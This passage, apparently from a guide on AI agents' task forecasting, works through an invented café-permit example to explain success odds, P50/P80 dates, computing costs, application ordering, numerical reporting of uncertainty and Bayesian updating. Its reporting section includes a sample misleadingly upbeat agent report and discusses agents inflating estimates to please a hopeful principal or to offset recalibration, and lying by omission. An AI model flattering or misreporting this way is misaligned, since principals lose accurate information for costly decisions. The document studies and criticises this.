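3. Calculates the opening week as 1 + landlord + the longest of (change of use + 4), seating permit and food registration.

If the landlord takes 3 weeks, the planning office 12 and the street authority 20, the café opens in week 1 + 3 + 20 = 24. The tables cause the delay in that run, since the kitchen is ready four weeks earlier. Food registration never delays the opening, so speeding it up wouldn't help the café open sooner.

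These inputs are simple enough to work out every combination exactly, and a simulation with enough runs would give nearly the same results. The café has about a 40% chance of opening by the end of week 26, a 6% chance of opening later, and a 54% chance of never opening because a step fails. If it does open, it has an 87% chance of being on time.

The agent can summarise the dates with two figures. *P50* is the date the project has a 50% chance of meeting, and *P80* is the date it has an 80% chance of meeting. If every step succeeds, the café's P50 is week 19 and its P80 is week 26. Across all the runs, including those where a step fails, there is no P50, because fewer than half end with an open café. An agent that reports "P50: week 19" without the 46% chance of opening would make the plan sound far more likely to work than it is.

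The principal can use the P50 as a rough estimate of the opening date, but should be careful about basing commitments on it. If the baristas' contracts start in week 19, there is a 48% chance of paying them before the café opens, even if every approval comes through. Starting the contracts in week 26 reduces that chance to 13%, though the café might then be ready weeks before its staff.

Asking for a cautious guess doesn't reliably produce a P80. Buehler and colleagues also asked their students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Only 49% finished by that date, so the students' worst case was about a P50. An office's stated goal isn't a P80 either. The City of Medicine Hat's *Application Review Times* (2026) gives a goal of reviewing building permits within 15 business days 80% of the time, but an agent needs to know how often the city finishes within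 that time.

Adding up the typical time for each step gives a date earlier than the P50. In the example, half of the landlords answer within one week and half of the permits arrive within eight, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 8 + 4, or week 14. Even if every step succeeds, the café has only a 20% chance of opening by then, because it would need a quick landlord, a quick planning office and a street authority that isn't slow.

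The simulation also lets the agent compare plans. If it applied for the tables only after receiving the change-of-use permit, the chance of opening on time, given that every step succeeds, would fall from 87% to about 54%, and the overall chance would fall from 40% to 25%. Applying for both at once is therefore well worth it, unless the seating fee is too large to risk losing if the planning office refuses. Losing one week at the start would reduce the overall chance from 40% to 35%. That drop is so large partly because the invented waits come in only three lengths, and one common combination ends exactly in week 26.

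The agent should test its estimates of the longest waits especially carefully, because it usually knows least about them. Suppose the slowest fifth of decisions on both permits took 30 weeks instead of 20. The P50 would stay at week 19, but the P80 would move from week 26 to week 36, and the overall chance of opening on time would drop to 30%. Each office's median would still be eight weeks, so an agent that looked only at medians would miss the problem.

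If the agent has real records, it should replace the three invented lengths with the actual waits of past applicants, corrected for pending cases. It should also rerun the simulation with both offices slow at the same time. In this example, that raises the chance of being on time, given that every step succeeds, from 87% to 90%, because the delays overlap. All these figures apply on the day of the estimate, and the agent will need to update them if weeks pass without an answer.

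## Estimating what the task will cost

A slow planning office costs the principal money because rent and wages continue while it decides. In the earlier lease example, a café that failed to open cost €40,000. These invented figures show how the total could get that high if the office refuses permission 20 weeks after the principal signs the lease.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for the agent | €200 |
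| Fees and drawings: €2,000 for the change of use, €400 for the tables, €200 for food registration | €2,600 |
| A lawyer to check the lease | €1,200 |
| The principal's time, 40 hours at €50 | €2,000 |
| Rent while waiting, 20 weeks at €1,000 | €20,000 |
| Wages before opening, 4 weeks at €1,500 | €6,000 |
| Ending the lease early | €8,000 |

The first four items come to only €6,000. The other €34,000 depends on the terms of the lease, the length of the wait and how early the principal hires staff. The principal's time is easy to forget because nobody sends an invoice for it.

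The real Stockholm café also spent much of its money on one-time setup costs, and less than $5,000 remained of its budget of more than $21,000, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in May 2026. An agent's mistakes cost money too. According to Willison, Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. If an agent can spend money without asking, the budget should include an allowance for bad purchases.

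### Computing costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how many tokens they will use. Eight models each attempted 500 software repairs four times. In separate sessions, the same models inspected the code and estimated the tokens needed without attempting the repair.

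Bai and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual token use was at most 0.39, and that every model systematically underestimated its use. The prompt included a worked example with a token count, which might have pulled the estimates down. But when they removed the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated by more.

Costs are hard to estimate partly because an agent's token use varies even when it repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues report that the most expensive of an agent's four attempts used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, on average, and that runs of one task differed by up to 30 times. A principal could budget for twice the usual cost and set a spending limit to guard against the rare run that costs far more.

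Agents may also underestimate the cost because they reread so much. With each call to the model, the agent normally resends the whole conversation, including every document it has opened. Suppose the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. After 20 calls it is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has read 580,000 in total. After 40 calls the model has read 1,960,000, more than three times as many. Providers give a large discount on text the model has read recently, but this text was still the largest cost in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues examined.

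For the café, waiting could cost more than writing the applications because of rereading. If the agent checks for a reply every hour for 20 weeks and rereads its 50,000-token file each time, it would read 168 million tokens, which would cost $210 at the $1.25 per million that Bai and colleagues list for GPT-5. Checking once a day would cost about $9. A simple program that starts the agent when an email arrives would cost almost nothing.

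Failed tasks can also cost more than successful ones. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them completed. An agent that bases its budget only on past successes may therefore set aside too little.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimate how long they will work, but agents seem to underestimate how many tokens they will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents underestimate how much they still have to spend more often than they overestimate it. Models may make these opposite errors because they learn from human writing how long tasks take people, who work more slowly, but learn little about how often an agent rereads its files. However, the studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and none tested this explanation.

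### Updating the computing forecast

Forecasts of token use improve a lot once the work has begun. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of past runs to predict an agent's total token use, and updated the prediction after each call. They tested it with six language models on software repairs, questions that required searching documents, exam-style knowledge questions and questions about long texts. Its error was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method before the work began, but 27.8% lower after completed calls.

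For software repairs by GPT-5.4, the average errors were:

| Forecast | Before the start | After completed calls |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
| The agent's own estimate | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| The median of past tasks | 179,000 | 130,000 |

The last column shows the errors in estimating the remaining tokens. By that stage, the agent's own estimate was hardly better than the median of past tasks, so an agent with a log of similar jobs could use the median instead.

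Agents were also too sure of their estimates. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for ranges that should contain the actual total 90% of the time, but the ranges agents gave before starting the task contained it only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide and contained the total 82% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues then replayed recorded runs, using TokenCast to decide when to stop them. This used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed spending limit, and the same share of runs reached the end. They didn't check in the replay whether those runs had solved their tasks.

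TokenCast needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar type of task, its errors were 31% to 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates, but with 20 examples of the new type, they were 15% to 18% smaller. An agent applying for its first café permits has no such examples. Computing is a small part of this café's costs, though. If it cost twice the expected €200, the extra expense would be less than one week's rent. Computing costs would matter much more if the agent also ran the café. On many days, Mona's model cost at least as much as the café took in, so the principal should subtract the cost of running the model when estimating what a successful café is worth.

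### Stopping at the first refusal

If the café needs every approval, the agent can stop paying for applications after the first final refusal, so the average cost depends on the order in which it files them. Suppose the principal already has premises and needs only two permits, which are decided independently. The application for tables costs €400 and has a 75% chance of approval, and the change-of-use application costs €2,000 and has an 80% chance.

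If the agent applies for the tables first, it always pays €400, but pays the €2,000 only if the street authority approves:

400 + 0.75 × 2,000 = €1,900

In the opposite order, the average is

2,000 + 0.80 × 400 = €2,320

The chance of getting both permits is 60% in either order, so applying for the tables first saves €420 on average and has no downside, as long as there is no deadline.

To find a general rule, let applications A and B cost *a* and *b*, and let their chances of refusal be *r* and *s*. Filing A first is cheaper if

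a + (1 − r) × b < b + (1 − s) × a

Subtracting *a* and *b* from both sides leaves −r × b < −s × a, which means s × a < r × b. Dividing by r × s gives

a / r < b / s

The agent should therefore file the applications in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of refusal. This ratio is €400 / 0.25 = €1,600 for the tables and €2,000 / 0.20 = €10,000 for the change of use, so the tables come first. An application should be filed early if it is cheap or likely to be refused, because an early refusal saves the cost of everything after it.

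The same rule works for any number of independent approvals. If two neighbouring applications are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers their combined cost. The swap doesn't affect the cost of earlier applications or the chance of reaching later ones, which requires both approvals in either order. The agent can keep swapping until no neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on this rule, which also applies to medical and mechanical tests when one failure settles the result.

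Calling the planning office about the address can be worthwhile before making either application. Suppose the call takes €20 of someone's time and reveals a fatal objection in one case out of 20. When it does, the principal avoids spending an average of €1,900, so the call saves about €95 on average, before subtracting its €20 cost.

### When the rule doesn't apply

The law may require a different order. Suppose the landlord's consent costs €1,200 for the lawyer and has a 90% chance. Its ratio is €12,000, so it would come last under the rule, but the planning office won't consider the change of use without it. If the agent gets the landlord's consent first and then follows the rule for the tables, the food registration and the change of use, the four approvals cost €2,978 on average. That is about €320 more than the rule's order would cost if it were allowed, but €440 less than getting the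 landlord's consent first and then taking the other three in reverse order.

Dependence between approvals can change the best order when there are three or more, but not when there are only two, because then the only probability that affects the average cost is the chance of getting the first. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the cheapest order becomes computationally hard in general when approvals depend on each other or have complicated legal requirements. The café's four applications have only 24 possible orders, though, so a short program can compare them all.

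The chance of refusal may be uncertain. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) studies how to choose the order when each probability is known only as a range. The agent can start by checking whether the order would change anywhere within that range. With the earlier range of 62% to 87% for the change-of-use permit, the ratio runs from about €5,300 to €15,400. The tables still come first unless their chance of approval is above 92%.

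Some refusals allow another attempt. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar extend the rule to manufactured items that can be repaired after failing a test. If the agent can respond to a refusal by applying for fewer tables, for another €400 and with a 50% chance of approval, the seating permit costs €500 on average and has a 12.5% chance of final refusal. Its ratio rises to €4,000, still well below the €10,000 for the change of use.

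For the café, the main limit on saving money by stopping early is delay, because the agent has to wait for one answer before it files the next application. Filing both permit applications at once costs €2,400, which is €500 more than the average cost of filing them one at a time in the cheaper order. But with the waiting times from the previous section, waiting for the seating permit before applying for the change of use would cut the chance of opening by week 26 from 40% to 16%. In the lease example, the principal gains €40,000 on success and loses €40,000 on failure, a difference of €80,000. Losing 24 percentage points therefore costs about €19,000 on average, so the agent should file both applications at once.

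De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, studied a similar trade-off in research projects that end when any stage fails. They showed that finding the schedule with the highest expected value, after discounting later money, is also computationally hard. The agent can instead add costs to its simulation of the opening date and compare a few sensible schedules.

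### Deciding whether to try

The average cost can mislead a principal about how much money to have ready. In the two-permit example the average is €1,900, but the principal pays either €400 if the street authority refuses or €2,400 if it approves, and the chance of approval is 75%. A principal with €2,000 could see the average, think the plan affordable and then run short after the first approval.

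The average cost is still the right figure for deciding whether to pursue the permits. The chance of getting both is 60%, so applying pays on average if having both is worth more than €1,900 / 0.60, or about €3,170. In the more expensive order, they would have to be worth more than about €3,870. If they are worth €3,500 to the principal, applying is worthwhile only in the cheaper order.

For the whole café, the comparison is between the gain from success and the loss from failure. If success gains *G* and failure loses *L*, an attempt with a chance *p* of success pays on average when

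p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

The €40,000 loss assumed a refusal after 20 weeks. If the planning office refuses after eight weeks and the principal stops at once, the principal saves €12,000 in rent and €6,000 in wages, which reduces the loss to €22,000. If the landlord agrees to start the lease only when the permits arrive, the principal risks only the first four items in the cost table, which total €6,000. The comparison below uses the 40% chance of opening on time and treats a late opening as a failure.

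| Loss if the café fails | Chance needed to break even | Average result at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000: refusal after 20 weeks | 50% | €8,000 loss |
| €22,000: refusal after eight weeks | 35% | €2,800 gain |
| €6,000: lease depends on the permits | 13% | €12,400 gain |

Making the lease conditional helps the principal far more than any saving on application fees. The landlord may be less willing to agree to a conditional lease, but even if the chance of consent fell from 90% to 45%, the average result would still be a gain of about €3,200. The conditional lease also protects the principal from errors in the forecast. If the slowest decisions took 30 weeks, the chance of opening on time would be 30%, and the average result would be a gain of €7,800 with the conditional lease but a loss of €3,400 if each failure cost €22,000.

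A task with a positive average gain may still be too risky for a principal who can't afford to fail. A 60% chance of gaining €40,000 and a 40% chance of losing €40,000 give an average gain of €8,000. A chain that opens 50 cafés a year could accept those odds each time, because its gains would probably cover its losses. Someone risking their savings on one café may sensibly decline.

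## Reporting the estimate to the person who gave the task

The principal can weigh the odds only if the agent reports them clearly, whether the principal runs a chain of cafés or is risking their savings on one. Suppose the landlord has sent the lease and the principal asks how the plan looks. The figures in the two reports below are invented, and most come from the calculations in earlier sections.

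A poor report might read:

> Opening the café should be straightforward. Most of the approvals are likely, and I've prepared strong applications. We should be open in about 14 weeks, and the fees come to €2,600. Permits always carry some risk. Shall I go ahead with the lease?

A better one takes fewer than 150 words:

> The café has a 40% chance of opening by the end of week 26 with permitted tables outside, if you sign documents within two working days. It has a 54% chance of never opening. If every step succeeds, there is an even chance of opening by week 19 (P50) and at least an 80% chance by week 26 (P80). Opening would cost about €28,000, and a refusal after 20 weeks would cost about €40,000. The least likely approval is the pavement permit, at 75%, which is the citywide rate. I put the planning permit at 80% because 24 of 30 similar applications were approved. The other three chances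 are guesses. Without tables, the chance of opening on time would be 55%. I recommend not signing the lease yet. Could you tell me by Friday whether to ask the landlord to start it only once the permits arrive? That would cut the loss from a refusal to about €6,000.

### What the better report adds

Nothing that happens later could prove "should be straightforward" wrong, because it doesn't describe an event. The better report states the outcome, the deadline and what the principal must do to meet it. It also gives the 40% estimate before the dates, which apply only if every step succeeds.

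An agent that reports "most of the approvals are likely" may be right about each one, but the principal needs all of them. The estimate of "about 14 weeks" is the sum of the typical times for each step, and the café has only about a 9% chance of opening by then. Giving two dates shows the principal how far the opening could slip even if nobody refuses anything.

The €2,600 in the poor report covers only fees and drawings. The €28,000 also includes the agent's computing, the lawyer, the principal's time, a typical 16 weeks of rent and four weeks of wages. It excludes fitting out the kitchen, on the assumption that the landlord pays for that. Few people would guess from a list of application fees that failure can cost more than success. After a failure, the principal has to pay to end the lease early and may also have paid rent for longer.

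"Strong applications" is the agent's opinion of its own work. The better report shows which figures come from records and which are guesses, so the principal knows which ones to question. A principal who has rented from this landlord for ten years may have a much better estimate than the agent's 90%.

US intelligence agencies have a similar rule. Since 2007, a directive has required analysts to state their confidence in a judgement and explain the basis for it. This was partly a response to the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which, according to National Intelligence University, was one of several that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. An estimate of 80% gives the same expected result whether it is based on 30 applications or on a hunch, but the principal should be much readier to revise the hunch.

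Naming the pavement permit as the weakest approval is more useful than saying "There are always some risks with permits", which would fit any project. It shows the principal where to act, perhaps by measuring the pavement or giving up the pavement tables. Without those tables, the remaining steps have a 62% chance of all succeeding, and 90% of successful openings would be on time because the café would no longer have to wait for the street authority. Together, these figures give the 55% chance of opening on time. The principal still has to judge how much less the café would earn without the pavement tables.

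The poor report ends with a request for permission to take the most expensive step. In the better one, the agent asks for a decision the principal can make now, gives a deadline and explains what the decision would change. The agent should also date the report and keep the calculations in a separate file, so that the principal can check any figure without reading them all.

### Why the chance should be a number

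If the agent wrote "unlikely" instead of 40%, the principal would have to guess what the word meant. Official bodies have tried to standardize such words, but their definitions differ. US intelligence analysts follow the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists its ranges, from 1–5% for "almost no chance" to 95–99% for "almost certain". Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* compares the definitions used by the National Weather Service and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and also gives the average answer from a group of residents.

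| Who uses the word | What "likely" means |
|---|---|
| US intelligence analysts | 55–80% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |
| National Weather Service | 80–100% |
| Residents, on average | 62.5% |

The café's 40% would be "unlikely" on the intelligence scale, where that word covers 20–45%, but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, where that phrase covers 33–66%. Two careful writers could therefore give the person who gave the task very different impressions of the same forecast.

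Publishing the definitions helps only somewhat. The psychologist David Budescu led a study in 24 countries and 17 languages in which people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities they conveyed. People's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their estimates closer to the official meaning, but still only 40% of people gave matching percentages, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma at SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested that people's own views of how probable the events were had influenced their answers. A principal who badly wants a café could let that hope affect how they read "likely".

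Language models may also use these words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on eleven expressions, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If an agent used "possible" to mean an even chance, an average reader would take it to mean about 37%. The models were interpreting words in isolation, though, so the study doesn't show which words an agent would choose when reporting the odds of getting a café permit.

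Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied expressions of confidence that models chose themselves. They collected human interpretations of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each, and used them to convert the wording of models' answers into probabilities. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues then worked out what each expression meant for a particular model from how often the model's answers were correct when it used that expression. The café's principal has no such list of meanings for the agent, and would not need one if the agent gave a percentage.

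Numbers don't seem much harder for models to produce than words. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to express its uncertainty as a number did about as well as versions trained to use words. People often find words more natural, so an agent can add them to the number, as in "40%, so it will probably fail".

An agent also keeps more credibility after an improbable event if it gave its estimate as a number. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, compared forecasts given in words, in numbers and in a mixture of the two, in cases where an event the forecaster had called unlikely then happened. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had used a number, either a single figure or a range. Among cafés with a 75% chance of getting a pavement permit, one in four will fail to get it, and the principal may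 be more forgiving if the agent wrote "75%" than if it wrote "likely".

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experiments suggest that reporting uncertainty as a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, though an agent, or the company that sells it, might worry that a range makes the agent look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

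On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. The poor café report has the same kind of vague sentence, "there are always some risks with permits", which might lower the principal's trust without adding any useful information.

Those were facts about the past and present, but the café agent is making a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested both kinds of claim in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In their first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. In their second study, 2,309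 people in the UK read estimates of either current or future deaths, and a numerical range again made little difference to trust. Vague statements of uncertainty could lower trust in both the number and its source.

However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists who forecast COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites research in which discussing uncertainty made a source seem more honest to 66% of participants, but notes that it can also make a source seem less competent to some people. In any case, the agent shouldn't aim for as much trust as possible, because a principal who learns that the landlord's 90% is a guess is right to trust it less.

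A range may also fail to convey how uncertain a figure is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the unemployment range for some readers and doubled it for others, and used weaker or stronger wording for those who saw no range. None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. If the agent gives 62–87% for the planning permit, the principal may react much as they would to 78–82%. The agent should therefore explain what the range means for the decision, such as whether signing the lease would be a mistake at 62% but sensible at 87%.

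### How people read a model's confidence

People are poor at judging from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to quiz and exam questions. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was correct. Those who read the models' ordinary explanations gave a higher estimate to a right answer than to a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

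Another part of the study varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave no reasons. People believed answers more when the explanations were longer, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the answers correctly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

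This is a good reason to keep the café report short. Three pages on the merits of the application might convince the principal that the planning permit was sure to be granted, without making the 80% estimate more accurate. The agent should keep what the principal needs for the decision and move the rest to the separate file.

Wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, perhaps because few of them knew enough to correct the model. The café's principal is in a better position because they can respond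 to a low estimate by changing the lease.

The models in that study are now very old, but a much larger experiment also found that people struggle to use a chatbot's stated confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were correct and others wrong. Some answers also came with a high- or low-confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, or a list of sources.

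The effects were small. Across the versions that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Initial trust was lower with percentages than with plain labels, but more trust wasn't always better, because many of the answers were wrong. Learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more than how the chatbot had presented it. On average, trust then fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence answer than among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

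Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, about what they thought a confidence figure meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed that a confident system had already checked the answer, so no one needed to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

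The café agent should therefore write "a 40% chance that the café opens by the end of week 26" and never "I am 40% confident in this plan". If it writes that it is 80% confident about the planning permit, the principal may think it has already spoken to the planning office. If it hasn't, it should say so.

The agent also shouldn't wait for the principal to ask. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by the same researchers, 72% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about financial planning. But asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways users checked its answers.

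None of these experiments tested reports on tasks that needed outside approval, and most participants had no money at stake. Someone about to sign a lease may read more carefully. A principal can easily check their understanding of the report by telling the agent what they think the 40% refers to.

### Pressure to sound hopeful

Someone who wants to be given a job has a reason to make it look cheap and likely to succeed. Flyvbjerg and two co-authors compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. They concluded that error couldn't explain how consistently the estimates were too low, and that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, "that is, lying". Understating the cost makes approval more likely, and by the time the true cost emerges, stopping may cost more than carrying on.

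The researchers explained in ENR, a construction trade magazine, that they had tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, and that the political ones fitted best. One of the forecasters they interviewed described how a minister pressures advisers, who pressure consultants, until the forecasts get "talked up".

The interviews are better evidence of lying than the cost figures, because honest errors can produce a pattern similar to the one in the cost figures. Suppose a principal asks three agents about the same café and hires the one that gives the highest chance of success. Even if all three are honest and unbiased, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about eight points too high on average. Governments make the same mistake when they choose the projects with the best forecasts. A principal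 can avoid it by choosing an agent for its past record and averaging the three estimates.

An AI agent's developer may have trained it by rewarding completed tasks, and the company that sells it may earn more if the project goes ahead. Both are incentives to report high odds, since a low estimate could lead the principal to drop the café and end the work. These incentives don't show that agents inflate their estimates on purpose. Tests of coding agents found strong overconfidence even where the agents had no obvious stake in the answer, so much of the error may be unintentional. Recalibration can correct an unintentional error if it is steady, but an agent that deliberately inflates its estimates could raise them again to offset the correction.

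A hopeful principal also puts pressure on the agent to raise its estimate. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate a welcome forecast more highly than an accurate one. If the principal writes "I've found the perfect place, this is going to work, isn't it?", the agent should keep its estimate at 40%, because it has learned nothing new about the planning office.

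The principal can test whether the tone of a message affects the estimate by giving the agent the same file in two separate conversations, one with a cheerful message and one with a doubtful one. If the average estimates differ over several attempts, the tone must be affecting them. The agent can also save its estimate before it reads the principal's views, then cite new evidence for any later change.

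In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks a model to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" and willing to disagree respectfully. It also counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. By that standard, an agent that knew about the rent and mentioned only the €2,600 in fees would be lying by omission, even though the fees were correct.

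OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec, since a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Under the October 2025 version, explicit instructions from a developer or user can override the default on honesty. A principal who hires an agent through another company should therefore ask what that company has told it to emphasise or leave out.

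### Objections to giving the number

The agent should report a figure like 40% even though three of the five chances behind it are guesses. Writing 40.1% would give a false impression of precision, but replacing the number with "unlikely" would leave the guesses just as uncertain and make them harder to see. It is more useful to check whether the imprecision affects the decision. If the chances for the landlord and the preparation were both 80% instead of 90%, the overall figure would fall from 40% to 32%. If both were 95%, it would rise to 45%. Throughout that range, the ordinary lease loses money on average and the lease that depends on the permits makes money, so the principal can decide without a more precise estimate.

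Professionals also complain that official scales are awkward. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The writer argues that analysts use words like "likely" because they are more effective than percentages, yet describes analysts as "quite unlikely" to use the scale and adds in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time. The complaint is fair for a quick phone call, or for a group that spends an afternoon arguing over which of seven categories to use. But the café agent has already calculated its number, so reporting it takes no extra work.

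A low number reported alone could also discourage a principal from a worthwhile attempt. With the conditional lease, the café would be worth trying even at a 15% chance, because success would gain €40,000 and failure would lose only €6,000. The agent should therefore report the gains and losses beside the chance, along with any change to the plan that would improve the odds. Exaggerating the chance could lead the principal to sign the ordinary lease, which loses €8,000 on average.

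A little optimism might be justified in some projects because hope can make people work harder. It would help the café less, because the opening depends mostly on officials, who aren't influenced by how hopeful the applicant is. Where the principal's effort does matter, the agent can report how much. For example, it can say that starting a week late would cut the chance of opening on time from 40% to 35%. That gives the principal a better reason to sign the forms today than hearing that everything looks promising.

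A principal who reads "permits can be unpredictable" in every message will soon skip it. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, expressions of doubt helped people when they appeared on the answers that the model was unsure about. Putting the same sentence on every answer couldn't have helped anyone tell those answers from the rest. The agent should therefore mention an uncertainty only if it could change what the principal does. For example, it should report the narrow end of the pavement, because the principal could measure it or give up the tables. It doesn't need to report the small chance that the food authority loses a form, which can stay in the file.

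## Revising the estimate during the wait and scoring it afterwards

The 40% in the agent's report applies only to the day the agent wrote it. Suppose the landlord consents in week 4, the agent files the remaining applications that week, and the planning office still hasn't answered by week 12. The agent has still learned something from the delay, because an office may approve and refuse at different speeds.

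### How silence changes the odds

Suppose the office's records show that 70% of approvals arrive within eight weeks of filing, but only 30% of refusals do, perhaps because officials negotiate before they refuse. (These figures are invented and replace the waiting times in the earlier timetable.) Of 100 applications with an 80% chance of approval, 80 will succeed and 20 will fail. After eight weeks, 56 of the approvals and 6 of the refusals have arrived. Of the 38 applicants still waiting, 24, or 63%, will get a permit.

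*Bayes' rule* turns this count into a formula. It follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(approval | silence) = P(approval) × P(silence | approval) / P(silence)

Silence can come before an approval or before a refusal, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

If refusals usually arrive sooner than approvals, the chance of approval rises as a request goes unanswered. For example, if 80 of 100 requests will eventually be approved, and 30% of approvals and 70% of refusals arrive within eight weeks, then 56 future approvals and 6 future refusals are still pending after that time. The chance of approval for a pending request has therefore risen from 80% to about 90%. If approvals and refusals arrive equally fast, it stays at 80%.

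The principal also needs the permit by week 22, 18 weeks after filing, because fitting out the café takes four weeks. The last two columns below assume that two-thirds of the approvals taking longer than eight weeks arrive by week 22.

| Decided within eight weeks | Chance of a permit after eight weeks of silence | Chance of a permit by week 22, when filing | The same chance after eight weeks of silence |
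|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of approvals, 30% of refusals | 63% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% of approvals, 50% of refusals | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 30% of approvals, 70% of refusals | 90% | 61% | 60% |

Even where refusals come early, the chance of getting a permit in time barely changes during the wait, so the agent should never report silence as a good sign without checking the deadline.

People find this kind of updating hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about a letter with an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and about a late bus that might have stopped running. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%. None of the students gave a fully correct set of numbers. Of their 122 answers, 43 treated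 the overall chance as fixed, like an agent that still reports 80% after months of silence. Another 38 treated the chance for each drawer as fixed, which would make the overall chance fall too fast, to 40% after four drawers.

Falk and colleagues helped students count the possibilities by describing the missing 20% as two locked drawers, and a third of the answers in one survey were then correct. But none of those students then solved the bus problem, which needs the same method, so an agent should do the calculation with a program each time. Unlike a search through a desk, which ends at the last drawer, the wait for a planning office has no fixed end. If some applications take years, the chance of an answer next week can also fall as the wait goes on.

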